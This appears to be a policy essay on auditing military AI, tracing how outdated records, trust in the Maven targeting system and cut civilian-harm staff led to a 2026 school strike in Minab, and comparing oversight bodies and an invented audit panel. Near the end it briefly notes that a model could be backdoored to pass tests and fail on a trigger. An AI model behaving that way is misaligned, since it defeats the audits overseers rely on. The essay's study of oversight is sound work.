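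Comparing recent satellite images with older ones might have revealed the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that the new walls and separate entrance would have meant little to a reviewer who saw only the latest image and already believed the area was military. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

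Most of what the public knows about Maven's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility, and Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

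Officials told Bloomberg that Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault only days before the war, which left less time to compile targets. They called the result a "cascade of preventable failures". The Russian business daily Vedomosti, in *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), reduces Bloomberg's account to old intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

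The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders ignored warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date, for "expediency". This is a different failure from a junior officer trusting Maven too much and not realising there is a risk, because the commanders would have known about the risk and accepted it. Both may have happened, at different levels, but training against automation bias would help only with too much trust in Maven.

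American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once and had started before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the Minab site, or who approved it. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. The person who approved this strike may therefore have been more junior than earlier rules required.

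### The missing civilian-harm specialists

Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role. The Pentagon had adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. According to Allam, the programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were.

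In 2025 Hegseth asked top commanders whether to cut the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all of them wanted to keep it intact, and that he cut it anyway. The inspector general's May 2026 warning that the department might be breaking the law was about these cuts. By August the department was considering restoring part of the programme.

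Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. For Minab, that is plausible but not certain. A specialist looking for civilians near a naval compound would probably start with schools and clinics, and this school was easy to find online. But if a proper assessment takes two hours, assessing 1,000 targets would take 50 people a full working week, so a small team would have to choose which targets to examine. It would probably start with those recorded as near homes, schools or hospitals, and might not have reached this building, which was recorded as inside a military base.

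### Maven, the records and the people

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Retired General David Petraeus, a former head of CENTCOM, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment and that the inquiry's findings remain unpublished. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it.

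Petraeus is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. But a human decision doesn't show that Maven was harmless. The person who approved the strike may have done so partly because Maven recommended it.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven's estimate was wrong. Maven may have recommended the site because a record called it a Guard Corps facility, in which case the software correctly processed false information. Or an image-recognition model may have labelled the building military, which would be an error in the estimate. An investigator would need the system's logs to tell which happened. Palantir's denial is consistent with the first explanation, but even then the software would have a design flaw if it gave a ten-year-old record as much weight as a recent one, or left out the warning about the record's age.

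The evidence that the data were wrong is much stronger, since nearly every account mentions old intelligence. American forces have made this kind of mistake without machine learning. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building and military databases failed to show that the embassy had moved there. Crootof (2026), in Lawfare, groups Minab with other preventable American strikes, including those that hit the Kunduz hospital and a family in Kabul.

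AI still made a difference, because an outdated record causes harm only when someone uses it to choose a target, and a staff that draws up target lists in minutes will use far more outdated records than one that needs hours.

If Maven had relied on the target database, checking its recommendation against that database could not have shown that the recommendation was correct, just as Lavender's own records could not expose Lavender's errors. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, approval could have caught the error only if the approver had checked a source independent of the old record, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

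A single strike can't show how often Maven is wrong. If the school and the sports centre were the only wrong targets among the first 1,000, the error rate would be 0.2%, far below the 10% that officers reported for Lavender. But nobody has published a check of a random sample, and outsiders mainly notice the errors that kill many people at once. The Minab strike also doesn't provide direct evidence about forecasts of attack, though a forecast based on equally old records could mislead a minister in the same way.

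### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. The mission criticised the United States and, in the same report, accused Iran of crimes against humanity in its treatment of protesters, so it is not obviously biased in Iran's favour.

The mission published its findings on the strike on 17 September. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, it concluded that the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from a strike on the compound next door, so the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. It did not find that the attackers knew children were inside, though the quoted wording could suggest this. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes the finding as one of recklessness, meaning that American forces knew there was a substantial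 risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Press reports disagree about which crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes a passage on "launching an indiscriminate attack", which concerns an attacker who fails to distinguish between military and civilian targets. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) also refers to indiscriminate attacks. EconoTimes instead quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which concerns an attack directed at a civilian building.

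Under either heading, much depends on what the attackers knew. Oona Hathaway of Yale University said that an honest mistake would not necessarily be a war crime, but that relying on old data might be one if it reflected "a reckless lack of care". The warnings that CNN's sources describe could therefore matter a great deal legally. A commander who never learned that the records were old can argue that the mistake was reasonable, but that argument is much weaker for one who saw a warning and ignored it to save time.

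The mission could not settle this point itself. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It could use satellite images, video, missile fragments and witnesses, but it had no American records of what Maven displayed or who read the warnings.

### The Pentagon's inquiry as an audit

The Pentagon's investigators can see those records. In March the department gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, whose name it has not released, according to Egypt Independent. Appointing an outsider is better than letting CENTCOM investigate itself, but the general still works for the defense secretary, whose cuts to the civilian-protection staff are among the reported causes. Outsiders also can't judge whether the unnamed general has relevant expertise. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it is not publicly known whether the inquiry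 obtained Maven's logs or could rerun the software.

The general submitted a first version of the report in April, and lawmakers say CENTCOM has held it since. An official told CNN that the report was delayed because the mistakes went back years and their causes needed further examination. That may be true, since finding out why a database entry stayed wrong for a decade takes time. The delay also meant that the command under investigation had the report while the public waited for it.

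The military also postponed a separate review. It normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three phases. For Minab, it finished the first two within a week, and they supported the conclusion that the strike was American. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the available intelligence to work out what happened. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that nobody had ordered this phase as of early July.

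CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the DIA could not carry out its review while the general's investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The first explanation is reasonable, but analysts who remember Kruse's dismissal have good reason not to volunteer for the work. The DIA is also a poor choice as the sole auditor of this strike, because it supplied the outdated data.

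Secrecy inside the military may have done more immediate harm. Sources told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews and let only a few officers see them, while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If outdated data in a database caused the strike, other entries could have been outdated too. CENTCOM could have sent every targeting team a one-page notice about the problem without naming anyone or deciding who was to blame.

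Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation a week after the strike. In March, 46 senators and 120 members of the House demanded answers in separate letters, and the UN's human rights chief urged Washington to finish its inquiry, according to Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* (2026). On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the inquiry's findings within a week, along with an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that "the investigation is ongoing".

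On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a publication date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections in November. On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

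Journalists have partly answered two of the questions that an auditor must answer after a strike, one about the data and one about whether anyone objected. Their answers come almost entirely from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the DIA or Hegseth instead of themselves. An official report with the relevant logs attached would let outsiders check the leaked account. The general's findings may already let CENTCOM check it, but so far they have not helped Congress or the public do so.

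### Checks that might have caught the error

The easiest check would have been to compare the target list with public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to do this automatically, using services such as Google Maps, and to pass anything odd to a person. If the software flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each flag took 20 minutes to examine, four analysts could finish the roughly 17 hours of work in half a day. An enemy could mark a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to a second look, not automatic removal of the target. Someone also has to read the flags, and at Minab nobody acted on the analyst's note.

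Commanders reportedly ignored warnings, so another warning might not have helped. A block that kept a building off the strike list until someone confirmed its use from a recent image would be harder to ignore. An officer who overrode the block would have to sign a written reason. In a sudden emergency, this could delay an attack on a real target. But the school was a fixed building that American satellites could have photographed at any time in the previous ten years, and the United States chose when to start the war.

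An independent audit of the target database before the war would probably have missed the school's record. If the database held 10,000 sites and the auditor checked 400 at random, the chance of picking the school would be 4%. But if 5% of the records were out of date, the auditor would find about 20 outdated ones, enough to justify checking every site close to civilians. Planting outdated targets in a prewar exercise would have shown CENTCOM whether its analysts caught such errors.

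Other proposals would have done less to protect the school. A weapons review examines a type of system before use, not each entry in its database. The Senate committee's proposed requirement to keep target records would mainly have helped investigators afterwards. The moratorium that Human Rights Watch wants would have kept Maven out of the decision, but the old record would have remained, and officers might have picked the same building from it. Their target list would have been shorter, though, and might not have included a minor naval compound.

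A check could still have been useful after the first missiles hit. Iranian media began reporting the attack on the school at 1:47 p.m., and strikes on the area resumed at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture argues that American forces had an opportunity in between to reconsider what they were hitting. To meet its legal duty to call off attacks on civilian targets, CENTCOM would have needed someone who was watching local news for reports of civilian deaths and who had the authority to stop further strikes on the area within about 43 minutes.

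## Who has the access, skill and independence to audit?

The general who investigated the Minab strike could see the military's records but works for the defense secretary. The UN mission was independent of the Pentagon but got no American records. Most possible auditors of a risk estimate face a similar trade-off between access and independence, because the organisation that uses a model usually decides who else may see it.

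### Five tests for an auditor

An auditor needs *access* to the model, its secret data and its logs that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the model's users. It also needs the technical *skill* to rerun the model and check the results, and enough *independence* that the model's users can't dismiss it, cut its budget or choose its questions. *Timing* matters because an audit can prevent harm only before or during the model's use, and can only explain it afterwards. The auditor also needs the *power* to stop the use of a faulty model or have it corrected.

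The table scores ten candidates, using the American version of each where there is one. The scores are judgements, and a well-run office could do better than its score. The last row is for a panel that does not exist yet, scored as if a law gave it full access and its members fixed terms.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Timing | Power | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | High | Low | Low | Before, during | Medium | They see operations up close, but commanders can overrule them |
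| Internal test offices | High | High | Low | Before | Medium | They can run the model, but they work for the department that wants to use it |
| Inspectors general | High | Medium | Medium | During, after | Low | They have a right to records, but they can only recommend changes and the president can dismiss them |
| National audit office | Medium | Medium | High | During, after | Low | It works for the legislature but has trouble getting intelligence records |
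| Legislative committees | Medium | Low | High | Before, after | High | They control money but have few staff who could test a model |
| Courts | Low | Low | High | After | High | Their orders are binding, but they must wait for a case |
| Suppliers | Medium | High | Low | Before | Low | They know the model but not how the government uses it, and the user pays them |
| Allies | Low | Medium | Medium | Before, during | Medium | They see what the user shows them, but can withhold bases or intelligence |
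| International bodies | Low | Medium | High | After | Low | States choose what to show them and can ignore their findings |
| Standing panel of cleared experts | High | High | High | Before, during, after | Medium | A law can give it access and secure jobs, but elected leaders would still decide on force |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because independence does not make up for a lack of access. The offices with the best access and skill are inside the defence department and are among the least independent. Legislatures and courts have the most power, but without help they could not tell a good model from a bad one. Expert panels and review bodies in other areas of intelligence give some idea of how well outside experts could help them.

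### Britain's advisers to the judges

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how intelligence agencies and police use surveillance powers such as phone tapping and hacking. Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the most intrusive warrants. A Technology Advisory Panel, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the Judicial Commissioners. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes the panel as a small group of academics, former spies and technical experts.

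Panel members can go inside the agencies. The *Annual Report 2024* of the Commissioner's office, IPCO, lists inspections they joined at MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, mainly to advise on technology and to learn how the agencies work. The panel's account of its year mentions no fault in any particular AI system.

The panel has so far influenced what inspectors look for by helping the Commissioner's office define which uses of AI to examine, including AI features inside ordinary commercial software. That definition now guides inspections. The panel has also written a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for a task, which IPCO says covers a model from the first concept to the use of its results.

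IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* explains that the panel makes no decisions and that its advice cannot constrain the judges it advises. Those judges can refuse a warrant, so the British system combines the panel's skill with the judges' power. In 2024 they refused 13 of the more than 7,000 applications they considered. As with an analyst who accepts 99 targets in every 100, the low refusal rate could mean that the applications were good or that the judges were lenient. The judges also asked for more information in 93 cases, and approved some of these only after the applicant had revised the request, which is better evidence of scrutiny.

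The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's interest in AI is limited to surveillance powers and their effect on privacy, according to IPCO (2025). A model that forecast an attack from intercepted messages might fall within that remit, but an inspector would check whether it intruded too far into people's lives rather than whether its probability estimates were accurate.

### The Dutch committee and the missing logs

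The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) comes closer to carrying out audits. It oversees a civilian service (AIVD) and a military one (MIVD), and describes its powers to investigate them as far-reaching. A law in force since May 2018 regulates the services' automated data analysis, from simple searches to profiling. The law covers an algorithm from its development or purchase to the decisions it supports, and forbids the services to take measures based solely on the algorithm's output.

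CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage II* (2019), a progress report on that law, rated the risk of unlawful conduct at each service in three areas: deciding which techniques the rules cover, checking that algorithms work, and using the results. Five of the six ratings were high. Neither service had told its staff in concrete terms how far they could rely on a result without verifying it. The committee had reviewed policies and instructions but not practice, so the ratings do not show that anyone had broken the law.

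In autumn 2018 the committee's technical specialists also obtained log files from three analysis tools, but could not tell from them whether staff had used the tools lawfully. They examined seven tools in a second round in September 2019, as CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* (2019) describes. One tool from the first round now recorded more. Two others, which allowed almost any kind of automated analysis, kept no record of what users did, and there was no complete list of who could use them.

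For the tool whose records had improved, the specialists matched the logs with lists of team members. They found that a few employees had unlawfully analysed data about intercepted communications without an approved request, which the committee could not have found by reading policies. AIVD then confirmed the unlawful analysis and began its own investigation.

In response, the services had made compliance a permanent part of their organisations by August 2020, with staff responsible for internal checks, according to CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage IV* (2020). The Dutch cabinet told parliament that the committee now saw a medium risk in automated analysis. The pandemic had kept the committee from finishing its tests of how the services used such analysis in practice, so the better rating was based partly on incomplete evidence.

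Some problems lasted much longer. In 2019 the specialists asked for an overview of which employees could see which datasets, but the services did not have one. For CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), the committee searched the services' own systems and traced how they used a sample of large datasets. It found several cases in which employees had access to restricted data that they were not, or were no longer, entitled to see. Progress may have been slow partly because the committee can mostly only recommend changes, although its decisions on how long the services may keep using certain datasets are binding.

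The committee judges whether the services obey the law, so it might pass a lawful model that was usually wrong. Specialists who can already search an agency's systems and read its logs have much of the access they would need to measure accuracy, but they have no legal duty to measure it.

### What Congress's audit office has examined

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Its reviews of military AI have dealt mostly with management. In 2022 it found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects was incomplete, partly because it excluded classified ones. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and could not fully identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed with most of GAO's recommendations from these reviews.

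Those findings were useful, since nobody can audit a model without knowing it exists, but the reviews did not measure how often any model was right. The GAO has done that kind of work before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 80% of its bombs. The GAO's auditors went through the classified strike records and put the figure at between 41% and 60%. They published an unclassified version of their report in 1997.

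A model that forecasts attacks would be harder for the GAO to examine. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An intelligence agency that ran the model could therefore refuse access, and the GAO could only complain to Congress.

### The inquiries into intelligence on Iraq

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because of intelligence estimates that it had weapons of mass destruction. The estimates, made by people rather than machine learning, were wrong. Three official inquiries later did much of what an auditor of a risk estimate would have to do.

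| Inquiry | Time taken | Access | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (Britain) | February to July 2004 | Secret intelligence reports, assessments and other government papers | Its remit left out the political decision to go to war |
| Silberman-Robb (United States) | February 2004 to March 2005 | Classified material from the intelligence agencies | It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence |
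| Chilcot (Britain) | July 2009 to July 2016 | Government papers, including Tony Blair's notes to George W. Bush | It could not compel witnesses or rule on whether the war was legal |

Butler's committee found that the secret assessments had warned that the evidence was thin, but the dossier that the British government published in September 2002 left those warnings out. It also found that secrecy inside the government had weakened the checks. When some defence intelligence experts doubted parts of the draft dossier, officials told them that a new report, too sensitive for them to see, supported it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that report in July 2003 because its source was unreliable.

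The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that American intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts started by assuming that Iraq had these weapons, then in effect demanded proof that it did not. The Chilcot inquiry found that British leaders had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", and that neither intelligence assessors nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

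These are largely the faults that an auditor would look for in a model's 90% risk estimate: a lost caveat, a bad source and an untested assumption. The inquiries found these faults because they could read secret papers, which outside critics could not do in 2002. The inquiries also led Britain to strengthen its checks on sources and create a post to oversee the quality of intelligence analysis, and the White House accepted 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations.

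But all three reported after the invasion, and Chilcot's report came 13 years after it. Even Butler's inquiry, which took five months, would be far too slow for a minister with 30 days' warning. The American and British inquiries of 2004 also left out the step from estimate to decision, so for years nobody with full access examined the whole chain in either country. A government that sets up an inquiry usually writes its terms, and it has good reason to leave out its own decisions. A standing auditor with a remit already set in law would be harder to restrict.

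UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found little to support the estimates. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody had formally re-evaluated the intelligence as those results came in. An auditor required to call for a new assessment when new evidence contradicted the old one could have done so in January 2003. The two governments might have gone to war anyway, but the members of Parliament who voted for it on 18 March would have had a better idea of how weak the evidence was.

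### What would an audit give away?

Governments object that every audit creates new secrets and increases the number of people who know them. The objection is strongest for a warning model, because a rival that learns which signals the model uses can hide them. But not everyone involved in an audit needs the same information.

The auditors need nearly everything, including the model, the raw inputs, the identity of important sources and the thresholds. Ministers and a few cleared legislators need the error rates, the main doubts and any failures. The public can learn whether an audit took place, whether the logs were complete, whether the model met the ministry's limits, and how many recommendations the ministry rejected, since a rival could do very little with that information. A public summary should leave out the list of warning signs, the threshold and the share of attacks the model misses,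 because a rival could do much more with those.

Publishing audit results is riskiest when the warning model has failed, because a rival planning an attack might strike before the model is fixed. The auditors could tell the legislators at once and delay the public announcement while the ministry fixed the problem. The delay would need a fixed limit, perhaps six months, because otherwise the ministry could keep its failures secret by never fixing them.

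The Dutch committee's June 2026 report is good evidence that detailed publication is possible. It has no secret version or annex, and it includes every unlawful act the committee found, although it describes some of the services' methods in general terms. Patel points out that in the United States, Congress required the government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release. The published versions, often redacted, have let outsiders judge whether surveillance programmes followed the rules.

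Both examples concern surveillance and data handling, though, and an enemy would gain more from learning what a warning model fails to detect. The examples therefore support publishing findings about process more than accuracy figures. The case for publishing an overall error rate is stronger for targeting models. An enemy can do little with the knowledge that 4% of labels are wrong, but people who live near the targets have an obvious interest in knowing it.

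Publication may also help the audited government. If a rival knows that independent experts check the warnings, it has less reason to fear a first strike based on a computer error, and so less reason to strike first itself.

The auditors' files are probably a bigger risk than the summary, because they would collect a model's weaknesses in one place. The Dutch specialists do their technical checks inside the services' systems. Other auditors could do the same and leave their notes there, so that there would be no second copy for a spy to steal.

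Audits also take staff time away from other work. In 2019 the Dutch committee acknowledged that the services were using operational staff to carry out the new law. It had no concrete evidence that this was harming operations, but it suggested that the national audit office look into it.

### A year's work for a cleared panel

Suppose a legislature creates a panel of seven experts with 20 staff. The members include statisticians, a former intelligence analyst, a retired targeting officer and an international lawyer. They serve staggered six-year terms, during which none of them may take work from the ministry or its suppliers. At $300,000 a person, the panel would cost about $8 million a year. In its first year it audits a model that warns of attacks and a model that suggests targets. All the results below are invented.

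From January to March, the panel copies each model and checks the records. It picks 50 model estimates from past ministerial briefings and looks for each one in the warning model's log. Six are missing, so the log has lost about 12% of the estimates that reached a minister. Any error rate based on that log would be unreliable, and the ministry has to find out why the estimates are missing before the audit can continue.

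The panel also asks what the ministry knew when it bought the models. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants suppliers of military AI to provide a standard document before the government awards a contract. It would describe the tests performed, representative training data, known kinds of failure and suitable uses. ARI argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. With such a document, the panel could compare the supplier's promises with the results, rather than having to reconstruct those promises from emails and sales presentations.

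From April to June, the panel examines the warning model. Attacks are too rare for the panel to confirm that the model's 90% is correct, but it can test how the model handles lesser events and find out what a high score depends on. It recalculates last year's highest score, 90%, several times, leaving out a different source each time. The score falls to 85% without the satellite images and to 35% without one informant's reports. The minister had thought the warning rested on many kinds of evidence, but it rested mostly on that informant. The panel then asks how the agency checked the informant, and whether any of the other sources were repeating the same story.

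ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. From July to September, the panel therefore tests the targeting model separately in two cities, checking 400 labels from each against evidence from outside the model's own database. It finds 8 errors in the first city (2%) and 36 in the second (9%). The second city's error rate is too far above the ministry's 3% limit to be plausibly explained by chance.

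The panel plants 50 wrong targets in an exercise, and the analysts catch 40. If they catch the same share of real errors, about 0.4% of all labels in the first city are wrong and still get approved (2% × 20%), compared with 1.8% in the second. The panel recommends that the ministry stop using the model in the second city until it passes a new test.

A model that passes in the first city could still fail later. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. The panel's staff therefore continue to check a small random sample every month.

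In October, the warning model reports a 90% chance of attack within 30 days. Because the panel already knows the model, three of its members need only two days to check whether the ministry is running the version they audited, how old the inputs are and whether the score again depends on one source. Their one-page report goes with the estimate to the minister and the leaders of the intelligence committee. They do not advise for or against force. If an attack seems to be starting, the minister can act without waiting for them.

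The three members review the estimate every week. On day 12 the neighbour sends half its troops home, and the panel asks the agency for a new assessment, which nobody did in early 2003.

In November and December, the panel sends its full report to ministers and the committee and publishes a short summary. It also checks whether the ministry has carried out the earlier recommendations, because the ministry may have promised to fix a log without doing so.

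### Who could make the ministry listen?

The panel's main weakness is its limited power. In Britain or the Netherlands, parliament could give it the right to suspend a model, but this would be difficult in the United States. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom Congress itself can remove, so a panel that answered to Congress probably couldn't order the Pentagon to switch off a model.

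A panel inside the executive branch could have that power, but a president could get rid of it more easily. Patel favours an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has access to classified programmes. In January 2025, President Trump removed that board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do its full work.

The best American option is probably a panel that answers to Congress, together with a law requiring the defense secretary to respond to its findings. If a targeting model failed its audit, the secretary would have 14 days to suspend it or send the committees a signed explanation for keeping it in use. The secretary could still ignore the panel's advice. But legislators would know the test result and the secretary's reason for keeping the model, or that the secretary had not responded, and they could use their control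 over funding.

A warning model that fails its audit needs a different rule, since switching it off could leave the country with worse warnings than before. The ministry should have to attach the panel's doubts to every estimate until it fixes the model.

The panel could also do harm if officers relied on its approval instead of checking the model's output, or if the panel grew reluctant to criticise a ministry whose cooperation it needed. The legislature could test the panel, much as the panel tests the analysts, by having a government laboratory plant a known fault in a copy of one model before an audit. The committee would then see whether the panel found the fault.
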